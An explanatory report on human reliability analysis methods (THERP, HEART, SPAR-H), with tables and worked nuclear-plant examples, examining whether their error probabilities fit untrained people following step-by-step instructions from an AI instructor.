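# Human error probabilities from industry and the reliability of untrained people following instructions

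## Human error probabilities and the question of guided beginners

Human reliability analysis is the branch of engineering that estimates the chance that a person will get a task wrong. Engineers developed it for weapons factories and nuclear power stations, where workers have had long training. The question here is whether its estimates also hold for a guided beginner, meaning a person with no training in a task who carries it out on instructions given during the work. The instructions come from an AI instructor, an AI system that tells the person what to do step by step and answers questions, with or without a camera view of the work. A related question is how often a guided beginner will complete a procedure of several hundred steps correctly.

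The answer matters to the debate on AI risk, where one worry is that capable AI systems could let untrained people do technical work that now takes an expert, including work that could do great harm. But a beginner with perfect instructions can still misread a scale, skip a line or tighten the wrong bolt. If that happens at one step in twenty, hardly anyone will get through a long procedure without an error, and AI advice will enable much less than its quality suggests. If it happens at one step in several thousand, such errors are not much of an obstacle. *Fifty Years of THERP and Human Reliability Analysis* (Boring, 2012) puts the usual values for skilled actions between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. That range lies between the two cases, so the conclusion depends a good deal on which end applies and how much to add for inexperience.

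### What a human error probability measures

A human error probability (HEP) is the chance that a person fails a given task on one occasion. Swain and Guttmann (1980), in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, calculate it by dividing the number of errors of a given type by the number of opportunities for that error. If workers at a plant set a dial 500 times and get it wrong 5 of those times, the HEP is 5/500, or 0.01, and the reliability of the act is 1 − 0.01, or 0.99. Swain and Guttmann dropped their earlier term, "human error rate", because some readers assumed that any rate is measured per unit of time.

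Swain and Guttmann define an error as an action outside the limits that the system can tolerate, and the term does not imply blame. Cutting a shelf two millimetres short is an error if the shelf must fit a groove, but not if it sits on brackets that allow for five. The same person's HEP rises as the limits tighten. A beginner's HEP can therefore be stated only for a particular act with particular tolerances.

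Analysts seldom have error counts for the exact task they are assessing, so they start from a nominal HEP, the error probability that a method assigns before accounting for the circumstances. They then adjust it for performance-shaping factors (PSFs), circumstances such as stress, training or the quality of the instructions that raise or lower the chance of error. The adjustment is often a multiplier. If an analyst judges that stress makes errors five times as likely, a nominal HEP of 0.01 becomes 0.05. There is no agreed list of factors, and Boring found that some methods use only one while others use as many as fifty.

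Every estimate of a human error probability (HEP) is uncertain, and analysts express the uncertainty as an error factor, the ratio of the HEP's upper bound to its median. Kelly and Boring (2009), in *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, a course they taught at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, give the example of a median of 0.001 with an error factor of 5. The range then runs from 0.0002 to 0.005, a factor of 25, and the true value has about a 90% chance of lying inside it.

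Recovery means noticing and correcting an error before it does harm, as when an operator turns the wrong switch and immediately turns it back. Dependence is the effect of one error on the chance of the next. Swain and Guttmann illustrate it with a technician who calibrates two gauges and has an HEP of 0.05 on each. Without dependence, the HEP for the second gauge is 0.05 regardless of what happened with the first. With some dependence, it might be 0.20 after a failure and about 0.04 after a success. The average is the same, but the errors cluster, so more runs of the work contain several errors and more contain none.

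### Steps, tasks and human failure events

A step is one instruction in a procedure, with one result that can be right or wrong. A task is a larger piece of work with a goal of its own. In Kelly and Boring's example, an analyst can treat switching off a piece of equipment as a single task or as three steps: finding the switch, turning it to "off", and checking that the green light has gone out.

Risk models of plants use a larger unit, the human failure event, in which a person or crew fails to carry out a whole function, often one with many steps. Boring and Joe (2014), in *Task Decomposition in Human Reliability Analysis*, quote the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, which defines the event by its effect on equipment, as the loss of a component, system or function because of something people did or failed to do. A crew can make several errors and still keep the function, and analysts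 normally leave such harmless errors out of the model.

An HEP of 0.01 for a human failure event means that the crew loses the function once in 100 demands, over all the steps involved and after any corrections the crew makes, whereas for a single step it means one error in every 100 instructions. Applying the crew's figure to each line of a 300-step procedure would therefore count the same risk many times over.

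Boring and Joe describe a European benchmark exercise, published in 1989, in which several teams of specialists estimated the probability of the same human failure event. Some teams split the work more finely than others without accounting well for the dependence between the pieces, and they arrived at lower HEPs, which Boring and Joe call unrealistically low.

The number of steps also depends on who does the work. Swain and Guttmann use the phrase "skill of the craft" for jobs that workers can do without written instructions, and their example is a plumber replacing a washer in a tap. "Replace the washer" is one step for the plumber. A beginner needs separate instructions to shut off the water, take off the handle and find a washer of the right size, and each instruction is another chance for error. A procedure that has 100 steps for a technician may well have several hundred for a guided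 beginner.

### Why nuclear plants needed the numbers

Serious reactor accidents are too rare for anyone to estimate their frequency by counting them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), known as WASH-1400, attempted to estimate the risk from the smaller failures that lead to an accident. These include pump and valve failures as well as human errors, such as leaving a valve shut after maintenance or responding too late to an alarm. A model that left out human errors would make the plant look safer than it is.

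Alan Swain and H. E. Guttmann of Sandia Laboratories, an American weapons laboratory, produced the human error figures in the reactor study. According to Boring, Swain had presented the first version of his method in 1962, and he and his colleagues spent the rest of the decade collecting data on human performance, mainly to support the reliable assembly of nuclear weapons. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Human Reliability Study* (1976), a memo from the year after the reactor study, describes the study's human error work as basically an extrapolation from fields such as aerospace and weapons, with some observation of operators on site. It also repeats the reactor study's statement that no actuarial database of human error rates in nuclear plants existed. Swain and Guttmann issued their handbook as a draft in 1980, the year after the accident at Three Mile Island, and in final form in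 1983.

In a plant risk model each branching point has two outcomes, success and failure. Analysts take the probability of failure from engineering data if the point stands for a machine and from an HEP if it stands for an operator. They multiply the probabilities of failures that must occur together, and they add the probabilities of failures any one of which is enough. (Adding is an approximation, and a close one while the numbers are small.)

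Kelly and Boring work through a case in which operators must isolate a reactor's coolant system from the system that removes leftover heat. The operators fail if they do not restore signal power (0.01), if they do not restore power to the control circuits (0.01), or if they close neither of two valves (0.005). The valve figure is 0.01 for missing the first valve multiplied by 0.5 for missing the second after missing the first. The total is 0.025, or one failure in 40 demands. If the two valve errors were independent, the second would also have a probability of 0.01, and the pair would add only 0.0001 to the total.

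Plant owners and regulators use such totals to see which failures contribute most to the risk and which improvements are worth the money. Swain and Guttmann thought their probabilities adequate for judging the relative merits of equipment and procedures within a plant, and for "gross comparisons among plants". Approximate values are enough for these comparisons, because an error common to all the figures largely cancels out. Estimating how often guided beginners succeed is more demanding, because the result is an absolute rate and any such error remains in it.

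Dozens of methods for producing HEPs now exist; a review that Boring cites identified 39. Three are especially well known:

- THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, is Swain's own method, in which the analyst breaks the work into steps, looks up a nominal HEP for each in the handbook's tables, and corrects it for stress, skill, dependence and recovery.
- HEART, the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique, has the analyst match the task as a whole to one of nine generic task types, each with its own nominal HEP, and then raise the figure for every error-producing condition, which is HEART's name for a PSF that makes errors more likely.
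- SPAR-H, the Standardized Plant Analysis Risk–Human Reliability Analysis method, is a simplified descendant of THERP in which the analyst classes the work as action (carrying out a known act) or diagnosis (working out what is happening or what to do) and scales the nominal HEP by eight PSFs.

### Slips and mistakes

A person can err in forming an intention or in carrying it out. Kelly and Boring teach this distinction using the psychologist James Reason's terms. In a slip, the person understands the situation but performs the wrong act. In a lapse, the person understands the situation but leaves the act out. In a mistake, the person misunderstands the situation, and so can do exactly what he or she intended and still be wrong. Slips and lapses are both errors in carrying out a step, so "slip" can refer to both.

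Suppose the instruction is to open the left-hand valve and wait until the pressure settles. Someone who means to turn the left-hand valve but turns the right-hand one has made a slip, and so has someone who answers the telephone and then forgets to wait. Someone who watches the gauge and decides that the pressure has settled while it is still falling slowly has made a mistake.

The methods rate slips and mistakes differently. THERP's tables deal mostly with slips in well-defined work, such as skipping a line in a written procedure, choosing the wrong switch or misreading a meter. Boring notes the method's heavy emphasis on omissions. SPAR-H gives diagnosis its own, higher nominal HEP. In HEART, the difference depends largely on which generic task type the analyst picks. Classifying an error as a slip or a mistake can therefore change the estimate before the analyst considers the worker's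 inexperience.

An AI instructor makes many of the decisions that the person would otherwise make, which is the best reason to think that figures for slips might be right for a guided beginner. The person must still judge some things, such as whether a part has clicked into place, whether a liquid counts as cloudy, or whether an odd smell is worth mentioning. People also depart from instructions on purpose. Swain and Guttmann count it as an error when a worker does a task his own way because he believes it is better than the prescribed one, and they warn that analysts who assume people will always follow instructions get HEPs that are too optimistic.

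An HEP does not cover failures in which the AI gives a wrong instruction and the person carries it out perfectly. The chance that the whole procedure succeeds depends on both the AI's accuracy and how well the beginner carries out the instructions, and human reliability analysis provides figures only for the second.

### From trained staff to guided beginners

Swain and Guttmann claimed only that an analyst can estimate, within broad bounds, a person's reliability at a task "for which he is adequately trained". Their handbook has figures for novices, but these are for plant staff with less than six months in the job after qualifying for it. A guided beginner has no such qualification. Swain and Guttmann expected most of their material to apply in chemical plants and oil refineries too, but those plants also employ trained people.

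The figures are uncertain even in the settings they were meant for. Swain and Guttmann call most of the HEPs in the handbook derived data, because they extrapolated some from related measurements, at times only marginally related, and based others on their own judgement. Many years later Swain told Boring he had always said the tables were "not written in stone", and that he was disappointed by how little research had been done to replace them with harder data. Jens Rasmussen, a Danish authority on human reliability, compared the handbook to a manual of surgery for a ship's captain, who can do quite a lot with it but will sometimes need a surgeon.

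Swain and Guttmann also excluded deliberate harm, by which they meant a worker damaging the system on purpose. This does not exclude the cases that worry people about AI, in which a person follows a procedure to a harmful end. That person still wants each step to go right, and can slip or misjudge like anyone else. Swain and Guttmann's definition of an error therefore still applies, but their error probabilities do not carry over as easily.

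Any error probability that THERP, HEART or SPAR-H gives for a guided beginner is therefore an extrapolation, and it could be too low or too high. A beginner lacks the skill of the craft and may not notice that a result looks odd, which would make the industrial figures too low. But many of those figures describe operators in an emergency, with alarms sounding and little time, while a beginner at a workbench can usually stop, ask the AI instructor again, and start over.

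## THERP: error rates for following written and spoken instructions

THERP is a natural source of figures for beginners following instructions because it treats each instruction separately. Its tables have separate entries for skipping a line in a written list, forgetting part of a spoken message and turning the wrong valve. The 1983 edition of the handbook, by Swain and Guttmann, differs from the 1980 draft in its tables and its treatment of diagnosis, so a figure can depend on the edition it comes from.

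Swain also co-wrote a companion guide to the final edition, *A Procedure for Conducting a Human Reliability Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants* (Bell and Swain, 1983), which works through several analyses from the first plant visit to the final probability. Bell and Swain also report that about 30 people, some of them new to the subject, tried out the handbook on a set of exercises, and that the results helped shape the 1983 text.

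### From a procedure to an event tree

The analyst first asks an operator to talk through the job, and keeps asking questions until the analyst could do it or at least follow every part. The analyst then breaks the job into steps and lists the errors a worker could plausibly make at each one. Leaving a step out is an error of omission, and doing it wrongly, for instance by picking the wrong switch, is an error of commission.

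Analysts rarely consider acts that nobody asked for. They may judge that an operator could pick the wrong switch, but they do not usually try to predict which one. This saves a lot of work in a plant where the staff know what to leave alone. It is less suitable for beginners, who may well touch something the instructions never mention.

The analyst then puts the errors on an event tree, a diagram that splits in two at every point where the worker could succeed or fail. After the first split, each probability depends on what has already happened. The analyst multiplies the probabilities along each path and adds up the results for the paths that end in failure. If a single error is enough to make the job fail, the analyst can end each path at its first error.

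Bell and Swain's simplest case is the monthly test of an emergency diesel generator. At the end of the test an experienced operator must make sure that the generator will start automatically when the plant needs it. The written procedure has more than ten items, with a space to initial each one. Using the 1983 figures, Bell and Swain find three ways in which the operator can forget this step:

- He works without the procedure (0.05) and forgets the step (0.05), which gives 0.0025.
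- He uses the procedure (0.95), does not check items off properly (0.5) and forgets the step (0.01), which gives 0.00475.
- He uses the procedure (0.95), checks items off properly (0.5) and still forgets the step (0.003), which gives 0.001425.

The total is about 0.009, or one failure in 110 tests. If the operator always used the procedure as its writers intended, the figure would be 0.003. Two thirds of the risk therefore comes from how people treat written instructions. The 0.5 probability of misusing a checklist is a default, and Bell and Swain tell analysts to change it if a plant is unusually strict or lax.

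### Leaving out an instruction

The 1983 edition has five nominal HEPs for omitting an item from written instructions. Each applies to one item in the list.

| Use of the written instructions | Length of list | HEP per item | Error factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker checks items off properly | Up to 10 items | 0.001 | 3 |
| Worker checks items off properly | More than 10 items | 0.003 | 3 |
| No check-off, or worker misuses it | Up to 10 items | 0.003 | 3 |
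| No check-off, or worker misuses it | More than 10 items | 0.01 | 3 |
| Instructions exist but worker does not use them | Any | 0.05 | 5 |

The 0.01 error probability for a long list without check-off has an error factor of 3, which gives a range of roughly 0.003 to 0.03. These figures depend on the length of the whole list the worker is using, even if the analyst is interested in only a few of its lines. They don't depend on the content of the step, so an operator is as likely to skip a line about a pump as a line about a gauge.

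These HEPs cover only steps that the worker leaves out. Errors in which he attempts a step but misunderstands the instruction belong elsewhere in the analysis. Such misunderstandings may be rare enough to ignore when a licensed operator reads a familiar procedure, but for a beginner they could easily be more common than omissions.

For spoken instructions, the chance of forgetting depends on how many the listener has to hold in memory at once. The 1983 edition has these HEPs for forgetting any one item, when the instructions are detailed, the listener does not write them down and the order does not matter:

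| Items to remember | HEP for a given item |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.003 |
| 3 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 0.1 |

Each additional item roughly triples the HEP, so a listener is about a hundred times as likely to forget a given item out of five as to forget a single instruction. Swain and Guttmann assume that people with more than five items to remember will write them down. Instructions spoken one at a time have the same HEP as a short written list with proper check-off, which is the lowest HEP for omissions in either table.

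An item is whatever the listener thinks of as one unit of work, which depends on experience. In Bell and Swain's main example, a junior operator leaves the control room to set valves on three levels of the plant, following spoken orders without a copy of the procedure. Operators told the analysts they saw the work on each level as a single job. Bell and Swain therefore count three items, each with an error probability of 0.01, although the job on one level involves ten valves. Somebody new to the plant might hear ten separate instructions for that level, which is more than the table covers.

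### Doing the right step wrongly

A worker who remembers the step can still carry it out on the wrong object. In the 1983 edition, the HEP for choosing the wrong switch from a panel of similar ones is 0.003 if only the labels tell them apart, and 0.001 if the switches are in clearly marked functional groups. The HEP for choosing the wrong hand-operated valve ranges from 0.001 for a clearly labelled valve set apart from similar ones to 0.01 for a badly labelled valve in a group that all look the same. All four figures have an error factor of 3.

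The probability of misreading a number from an instrument is 0.001 for a digital display, 0.003 for a meter with a needle, 0.006 for a chart recorder and 0.01 for a graph. These values also come from the 1983 edition and have an error factor of 3.

Design can matter more than any of this. Bell and Swain suggest a probability of 0.0001, with an error factor of 10, for turning a two-position switch the wrong way. The 1980 draft gives 0.5 for turning a control the wrong way under stress when its design goes against what most people expect, according to *PSY 330 Human Factors* (2000), a set of college lecture slides. The slides also quote 0.003 from the draft for picking the wrong control out of a group of identical, labelled ones, so the two editions agree on that figure.

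An operator can get one instruction wrong in several ways, so its HEP is often the sum of several table entries. In an example from Bell and Swain, an operator returns a pump to service after its monthly test by closing one valve, opening two others and setting a switch to automatic. In the first version of the example, the two valves to be opened have adjacent switches, which the operator treats as one, and none of the controls is easily confused with another. The three possible omissions each have a probability of 0.003, so the HEP for the whole restoration is about 0.01.

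In the second version the instructions are the same, but the switches are far apart and sit among similar ones, the label on the hand-operated valve is unclear, and the valve tends to stick. There are now ten ways to fail, eight with a probability of 0.003 and two with 0.005, and the total rises to 0.03. An analyst who counted only omissions would underestimate the risk in this version by more than half.

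### Stress and experience

Unless a table states otherwise, the nominal HEPs apply when the plant is running normally, lighting and noise are acceptable, nobody has to wear protective clothing, and stress is at its optimal level, with enough going on to keep people alert. They apply to licensed, qualified staff who have been in their present jobs for at least six months. When conditions are different, the analyst adjusts the figure.

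Some adjustments apply to one error only. If a display is unusually hard to read, for example, the analyst moves its HEP towards the upper bound. Others apply to the whole job, and stress and experience are the most common of these. For them Swain and Guttmann supply a set of multipliers in the 1983 edition:

| Stress | Type of task | Skilled worker | Novice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very low (too little to do) | Any | ×2 | ×2 |
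| Optimum | Step-by-step | ×1 | ×1 |
| Optimum | Dynamic | ×1 | ×2 |
| Moderately high (heavy task load) | Step-by-step | ×2 | ×4 |
| Moderately high (heavy task load) | Dynamic | ×5 | ×10 |
| Extremely high (threat) | Step-by-step | ×5 | ×10 |
| Extremely high (threat) | Dynamic, or diagnosis | HEP of 0.25 | HEP of 0.50 |

The two entries in the last row are complete HEPs, each with an error factor of 5. They replace the nominal figure instead of multiplying it. A step-by-step task consists of one well-defined action, such as turning a switch. A dynamic task involves more interaction with the equipment. The worker may have to make decisions, keep track of several things, or watch a gauge while doing something else.

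Regulators still teach THERP. In *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA) Training Course*, Boring and Gertman (2016) set an exercise in which a supervisor reads out an emergency procedure and an operator carries it out just after a radiation alarm. They treat the whole job as work under threat. For a skilled operator taking single, well-defined actions, this multiplies the HEP by 5, so the HEP for choosing the wrong switch rises from 0.003 to 0.015.

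In the novice column, step-by-step work has a multiplier of 1 under an ordinary task load, so a novice is as reliable as an experienced worker. The multiplier rises to 4 under a heavy task load and to 10 under threat. An AI instructor that gives one clear action at a time would seem to put a beginner in the first of these rows, with the same HEPs as a reactor operator.

A note to the table defines a skilled worker as someone with at least six months' experience in the tasks being assessed, and a novice as someone with less. Both must hold the required licence or certificate. Bell and Swain's worksheet also separates workers at six months. A novice in THERP is therefore new to the job but has finished training and passed the tests. The table has no column for people without training.

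The multiplier of 1 therefore compares two trained people, and reflects a judgement that a few more months on the job make little difference to simple actions in calm conditions. It doesn't show how much the training helped, because both people have had it. An analyst who applied the multiplier to an untrained person would be assuming that training in a task has no effect on how well people do it.

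The figures in THERP's novice column are at most twice those for a skilled worker, and THERP makes no other allowance for inexperience. This may be about right for a new employee, but it could be far too small for someone who has never held the tool. The handbook has no evidence that would settle this.

### Dependence between steps

The next adjustment is for dependence between two steps or two people. Operators in the same room, for example, may share the same wrong idea. Swain and Guttmann use five levels of dependence, each with its own equation. In the equations below, N is the HEP for the second step on its own, and the result is the HEP for that step if the first has failed. The last column uses N = 0.01.

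| Level of dependence | HEP after a failure | Value when N = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 0.01 |
| Low | (1 + 19N)/20 | 0.0595 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N)/7 | 0.151 |
| High | (1 + N)/2 | 0.505 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 |

When N is 0.01 or less, analysts can use the round values 0.05, 0.15 and 0.5 for low, moderate and high dependence. At an N of 0.01, even low dependence makes an error about six times as likely. The equations for success have the same form. If the first step succeeds and dependence is high, the chance of success on the second rises from 0.99 to (1 + 0.99)/2, or 0.995, and its HEP falls to 0.005.

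Analysts choose the level of dependence by judgement, as Bell and Swain admit there are "no cut-and-dried rules". They suggest starting with the extremes. Dependence is complete if one action causes the other and zero if the two are unrelated. Otherwise the analyst decides whether the case is much closer to zero (low), very close to complete (high) or hard to place (moderate).

The five equations cover only cases in which one error makes the next more likely. If an error instead makes people more careful, the analyst needs another basis for the estimate. This may matter for beginners, who might lose their composure after a first mistake but might also slow down.

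### Checkers and other ways to recover

Bell and Swain advise analysts to leave recovery until late, because it can only lower the risk. If a job looks safe enough without it, nobody needs to spend time on it. One common form of recovery is a second person who checks the work. The 1983 edition has these HEPs for a checker who fails to notice another person's error, all with an error factor of 5:

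| Type of check | Chance of missing the error |
|---|---|
| Routine check, with written materials | 0.1 |
| Routine check, without written materials | 0.2 |
| Special one-off check, with something to alert the checker | 0.05 |
| Check that requires active work, such as a measurement | 0.01 |
| Routine check by the person who reads out the steps, in a team of two | 0.5 |

These figures are high compared with those for doing the work. Bell and Swain explain that a checker expects to find a switch in the right position, and so tends to see it there even when it is not. The last entry, for a partner who misses half of the errors, is probably the closest THERP comes to an instructor who reads out steps and watches a beginner follow them.

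A check can also fail because nobody carries it out. In the generator example, Bell and Swain add a second operator to look at the switch soon after the test. The supervisor may forget to send him (probability 0.01), he may forget to look (0.001), or he may look and miss the error (0.05), so the check fails with a probability of about 0.06. Adding it lowers the chance that the generator stays in the wrong mode from 0.009 to 0.00054, a factor of about 17. Bell and Swain warn that a checker does not ordinarily help this much. In the pump example they give no credit for the supervisor's signature on the test form, because it shows only that he has seen the form.

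How long an error lasts also matters. If nobody checks the generator until the next monthly test, the chance that it is out of action at any moment is 0.009. An inspection halfway through the month, with a 0.05 chance of missing the fault, reduces that to about 0.005.

### A full calculation

Bell and Swain's longest example uses all of the steps. A reactor has a small leak in its cooling system, and experienced operators are following a written emergency procedure. They must keep pressure and temperature within limits marked on a graph, start the cooldown, and change over some valves when the water in a storage tank falls to six feet. The task analysis lists 27 possible errors in these control room actions. A specialist on the plant's systems decides that nine of them would cause a failure and sets two others aside for separate study.

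Misreading the graph is the largest of the nine. Its nominal HEP in the 1983 edition is 0.01, but keeping the plant within the curve is a dynamic task and stress is moderately high, so the HEP becomes 0.05. A second operator is in the room, but he is busy on the telephone and relies heavily on his colleague, so Bell and Swain assume high dependence. His chance of missing the error is then (1 + 0.05)/2 = 0.525. The chance of an uncaught misreading is 0.05 × 0.525, or about 0.026.

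With the other eight errors included, the probability of failure is 0.082. An operator who forgets to watch the tank may still recover by responding to its low-level alarm. Bell and Swain assume that ten alarms are sounding by then and put the chance of missing this one at 0.05, which lowers the probability of failure to 0.073. They then consider two equipment changes, replacing a chart recorder with a digital display and using a graph that is easier to read. Together these lower the probability to 0.042, a larger reduction than the alarm provides.

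The trained junior operator who sets the valves on the three lower levels does worse. He has three spoken items to remember, each with a nominal HEP of 0.01. Bell and Swain double this for stress and again for the heat and discomfort of protective clothing, which makes 0.04. There is also a 0.01 chance that nobody sends him. Any one of these errors counts as a failure, so the probability of failure is 1 − 0.99 × 0.96³, or about 0.12 (one in eight). Bell and Swain call the two doublings conservative, and the estimate does not yet allow for recovery.

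A beginner in a quiet room has none of these pressures. On the 1983 figures, each of the same three spoken items would have an HEP of 0.01 without the stress and the clothing, and 0.001 if the instructions also came one at a time. Circumstances can therefore change a THERP estimate by a factor of 40, while the allowance for a novice is at most a factor of 2. Only measurements of untrained people can show whether inexperience really has such a small effect.

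### Where the numbers came from

Swain (1963) described an early version of THERP as an extension of L. W. Rook's quantitative approach to reducing errors in industrial production, and said that little had been published on estimates of this kind. The first data bank on human reliability, the AIR Data Store, was then only a year old, according to Kelly and Boring. It relied on laboratory studies, which are an uncertain guide to work in the field.

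Researchers then turned to power stations. Swain (1978), in *Summary of Project to Develop Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis*, reported that he and Guttmann had been working for two years on generic error probabilities to expand on those in the 1975 reactor study. For the 1980 draft of the handbook, they drew on seven kinds of source: nuclear plants, plant simulators, the process industries, other industrial and military data, field studies, experiments with artificial tasks, and expert opinion. For extreme stress they had to use military studies, particularly Ronan's of aircrew in emergencies and Berkun's of soldiers who were led to believe that they were in danger.

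The error factors have a weaker basis than the HEPs. Bell and Swain state that the factors rest on subjective judgement and are not statistical confidence limits. Much less information was available on errors of interpretation and decision than on errors in following rules. The 1983 edition has a new model for diagnosis, but it estimates how a whole control room crew performs over time and is hard to apply to one person. Later methods, including SPAR-H, use some of these numbers.

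Swain and his colleagues argued that the figures could be used outside the settings they came from. Bell and Swain wrote that a task in a factory and a task in a reactor can involve the same cues, interpretation and response, in which case the only real difference may be the name of the facility. The behaviour has to match, but the equipment can be quite different. They want a specialist in human performance to judge how close the match is, and they tell analysts to prefer better data wherever they can find it.

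Much of what a guided beginner does would qualify by that standard. Reading a meter is the same act at a workbench as in a control room, and so is picking one labelled valve out of four. But the argument supports applying a figure to a different task only if the kind of person stays the same. Nearly all the assembly workers, aircrew and plant operators behind the data had been trained for their work.

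## HEART: task types and error-producing conditions

THERP multiplies the HEP by at most 2 for a novice. HEART has separate factors of up to 3 for inexperience and up to 17 for unfamiliarity, so it can produce a much higher HEP for a beginner. HEART is also quicker to use because the analyst can rate a task as a whole.

Jeremy Williams proposed HEART in 1985 to help engineers estimate how likely human error is and design against it. Salmon, Stanton and Walker (2003), in *Human Factors Design Methods Review*, list the Sizewell B nuclear power station among the British plants whose risk assessments used it. Bell and Holroyd (2009), in *Review of human reliability assessment methods*, a survey for the British safety regulator, class HEART as a generic method, and THERP and SPAR-H as nuclear methods with wider uses. More recently, *Estimating the impact of label design* applied HEART to drug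 administration, and *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (2026) lists it among current methods for analysing human error.

### The nine task types

*Human Reliability Analysis Methods* (Chandler, Chang and colleagues, 2006), a guide for NASA, gives these values for the generic task types. The bounds are the 5th and 95th percentiles.

| Type | Task | Nominal HEP | Bounds |
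|---|---|---|---|
| A | Totally unfamiliar, done at speed, with no real idea of what may follow | 0.55 | 0.35–0.97 |
| B | Changing or restoring the state of a system in a single attempt, with no supervision or procedures | 0.26 | 0.14–0.42 |
| C | Complex, needing a lot of understanding and skill | 0.16 | 0.12–0.28 |
| D | Fairly simple, but done fast or with little attention | 0.09 | 0.06–0.13 |
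| E | Routine, fast and well practised, needing little skill | 0.02 | 0.007–0.045 |
| F | Changing or restoring the state of a system by following procedures, with some checking | 0.003 | 0.0008–0.007 |
| G | Completely familiar, done several times an hour by a highly trained and motivated person with time to correct errors | 0.0004 | 0.00008–0.009 |
| H | Responding to a system's command, with an automatic supervisor that interprets the system's state accurately | 0.00002 | 0.000006–0.0009 |
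| M | Anything that fits none of the other types | 0.03 | 0.008–0.11 |

Types B and F cover the same kind of work, but the worker has one attempt and no help in type B, and written procedures and some checking in type F. The nominal HEP is almost 90 times lower in type F, so by these figures good instructions matter a great deal. Type F is the closest match for a guided beginner, since the AI instructor supplies the procedure.

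The figure for type F covers a whole task. Chandler and colleagues explain that the task descriptions already include the effects of recovery and of dependence between steps, and that HEART has no procedure for splitting a task up. Salmon and colleagues, however, tell analysts to break the work down first and give each of the smallest steps its own task type. Bell and Swain used THERP to calculate an HEP of about 0.01 for returning a pump to service, a job with four actions. In HEART, the same job would have an HEP of 0.003 as a single type F task and about 0.012 as four type F tasks.

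### The formula

The nominal HEPs are for perfect conditions. Williams's list has 38 error-producing conditions, each with a maximum multiplier, E. For every condition that applies, the analyst judges what share of its full effect is present. This share, P, runs from 0 to 1. The formula is

HEP = nominal HEP × [(E₁ − 1) × P₁ + 1] × [(E₂ − 1) × P₂ + 1] × …

with one bracket for each condition. If P is 0, the bracket equals 1 and the condition has no effect. If P is 1, the bracket equals E.

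Salmon and colleagues reproduce a textbook example of a type F task with five such conditions:

| Condition | E | P | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Need to unlearn an old technique | 6 | 1.0 | 6.0 |
| Wrong idea of the risk | 4 | 0.8 | 3.4 |
| Conflict between objectives | 2.5 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Inexperience | 3 | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| Low morale | 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.12 |

Multiplying 0.003 by all five factors gives 0.27, or just over one failure in four. The largest factor applies when someone has to unlearn an old technique. A complete beginner has nothing to unlearn, so in this respect would do better than an experienced worker whose plant has just changed its methods.

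### Conditions close to a beginner's position

These are the conditions most likely to apply to a beginner, with their original multipliers:

| Condition | Maximum multiplier |
|---|---|
| Unfamiliarity with a situation that may be important but is rare or new | 17 |
| Too little time to notice and correct errors | 11 |
| No obvious way to undo an action | 8 |
| Unclear standard of performance | 5 |
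| Poor or ambiguous feedback | 4 |
| No clear and prompt confirmation that an action has worked | 4 |
| Inexperience | 3 |
| Poor information from procedures or from other people | 3 |
| Little or no independent checking | 3 |
| Education that does not match the task | 2 |
| High emotional stress | 1.3 |

The multiplier of 11 applies when there is too little time to catch errors. A person who works fast but can check the result afterwards is less affected than one whose first attempt is final.

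Williams also suggests a remedy for each condition, which helps clarify what the condition means. The remedy for slow or incomplete feedback is a system that responds within four seconds and tells people enough to go on to the next part of the task with confidence. A beginner who cannot tell whether they have tightened a fitting enough lacks that kind of feedback. The remedy for missing checks is an independent check by people or systems with no stake in the result. Type F already assumes some checking, so an analyst who chooses it and then applies the full factor of 3 for a lack of checks contradicts that choice.

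Emotional stress had one of the smallest multipliers on HEART's original list. THERP's multipliers for work under threat are several times larger, so the two methods give very different estimates of how much fear increases the chance of error.

### Inexperience and unfamiliarity

The difference between the two conditions matters here because a guided beginner seems to meet both. *Human reliability analysis in de-energization of power line using HEART* (Aghaei, Mirzaei Aliabadi and colleagues, 2021) gives the full wording of the conditions, and the one for inexperience includes an example: "a newly-qualified tradesman, but not an 'expert'". Such a person has finished training and can do the job but has not done it many times, much like THERP's licensed novice. The factor of 3 therefore measures a lack of practice in someone who has been trained, so it does not cover an untrained person.

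Unfamiliarity concerns the situation, so an engineer with thirty years in a plant can be unfamiliar with a fault that occurs once in a decade, while a newly qualified electrician may be familiar with the socket he fits every day. The remedies in Chandler and colleagues fit this reading. For unfamiliarity, they say managers should train operators to recognise rare conditions, have them practise in simulations and teach them the possible consequences. For inexperience, managers should specify how much experience a job requires and not relax the requirement for convenience.

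The definition of unfamiliarity, taken literally, covers a guided beginner, to whom nearly every step is new. But the remedies suggest that Williams was thinking of trained staff who meet something unexpected and have to decide what to do about it. Someone with an AI instructor has less to decide, so part of the factor of 17 may not apply, though the method gives no way to work out how much.

An analyst could reasonably apply HEART's factor of 3 for inexperience, its factor of 17 for unfamiliarity, or both, which multiply to 51. Salmon and colleagues criticise HEART for ignoring interactions between conditions, and that matters here. The two conditions are clearly separate for a veteran facing a rare fault, but a beginner's only problem is never having done anything like the task before, so multiplying the factors may count it twice.

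### A worked example for a beginner

Suppose a beginner follows a procedure to set up a piece of equipment, with some checking. The analyst chooses type F, with a nominal HEP of 0.003, and treats inexperience as fully present, which raises the HEP to 0.009.

The analyst then decides that the instructions make up for half of the effect of unfamiliarity. The factor is (17 − 1) × 0.5 + 1 = 9, and the HEP becomes 0.081. The beginner is also somewhat nervous. A 2016 review of the method raised the multiplier for stress to 2, and half of that effect gives a factor of 1.5. The final HEP is 0.003 × 3 × 9 × 1.5, or about 0.12. The beginner would fail about one time in eight, compared with one time in 333 for a worker in perfect conditions.

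Most of the increase comes from the proportion chosen for unfamiliarity. With everything else unchanged, the result varies like this:

| Share of unfamiliarity present | Factor | HEP |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.014 |
| 0.1 | 2.6 | 0.035 |
| 0.25 | 5 | 0.068 |
| 0.5 | 9 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 17 | 0.23 |

Two careful analysts could easily choose 0.1 and 0.5, and their answers would differ by a factor of more than three.

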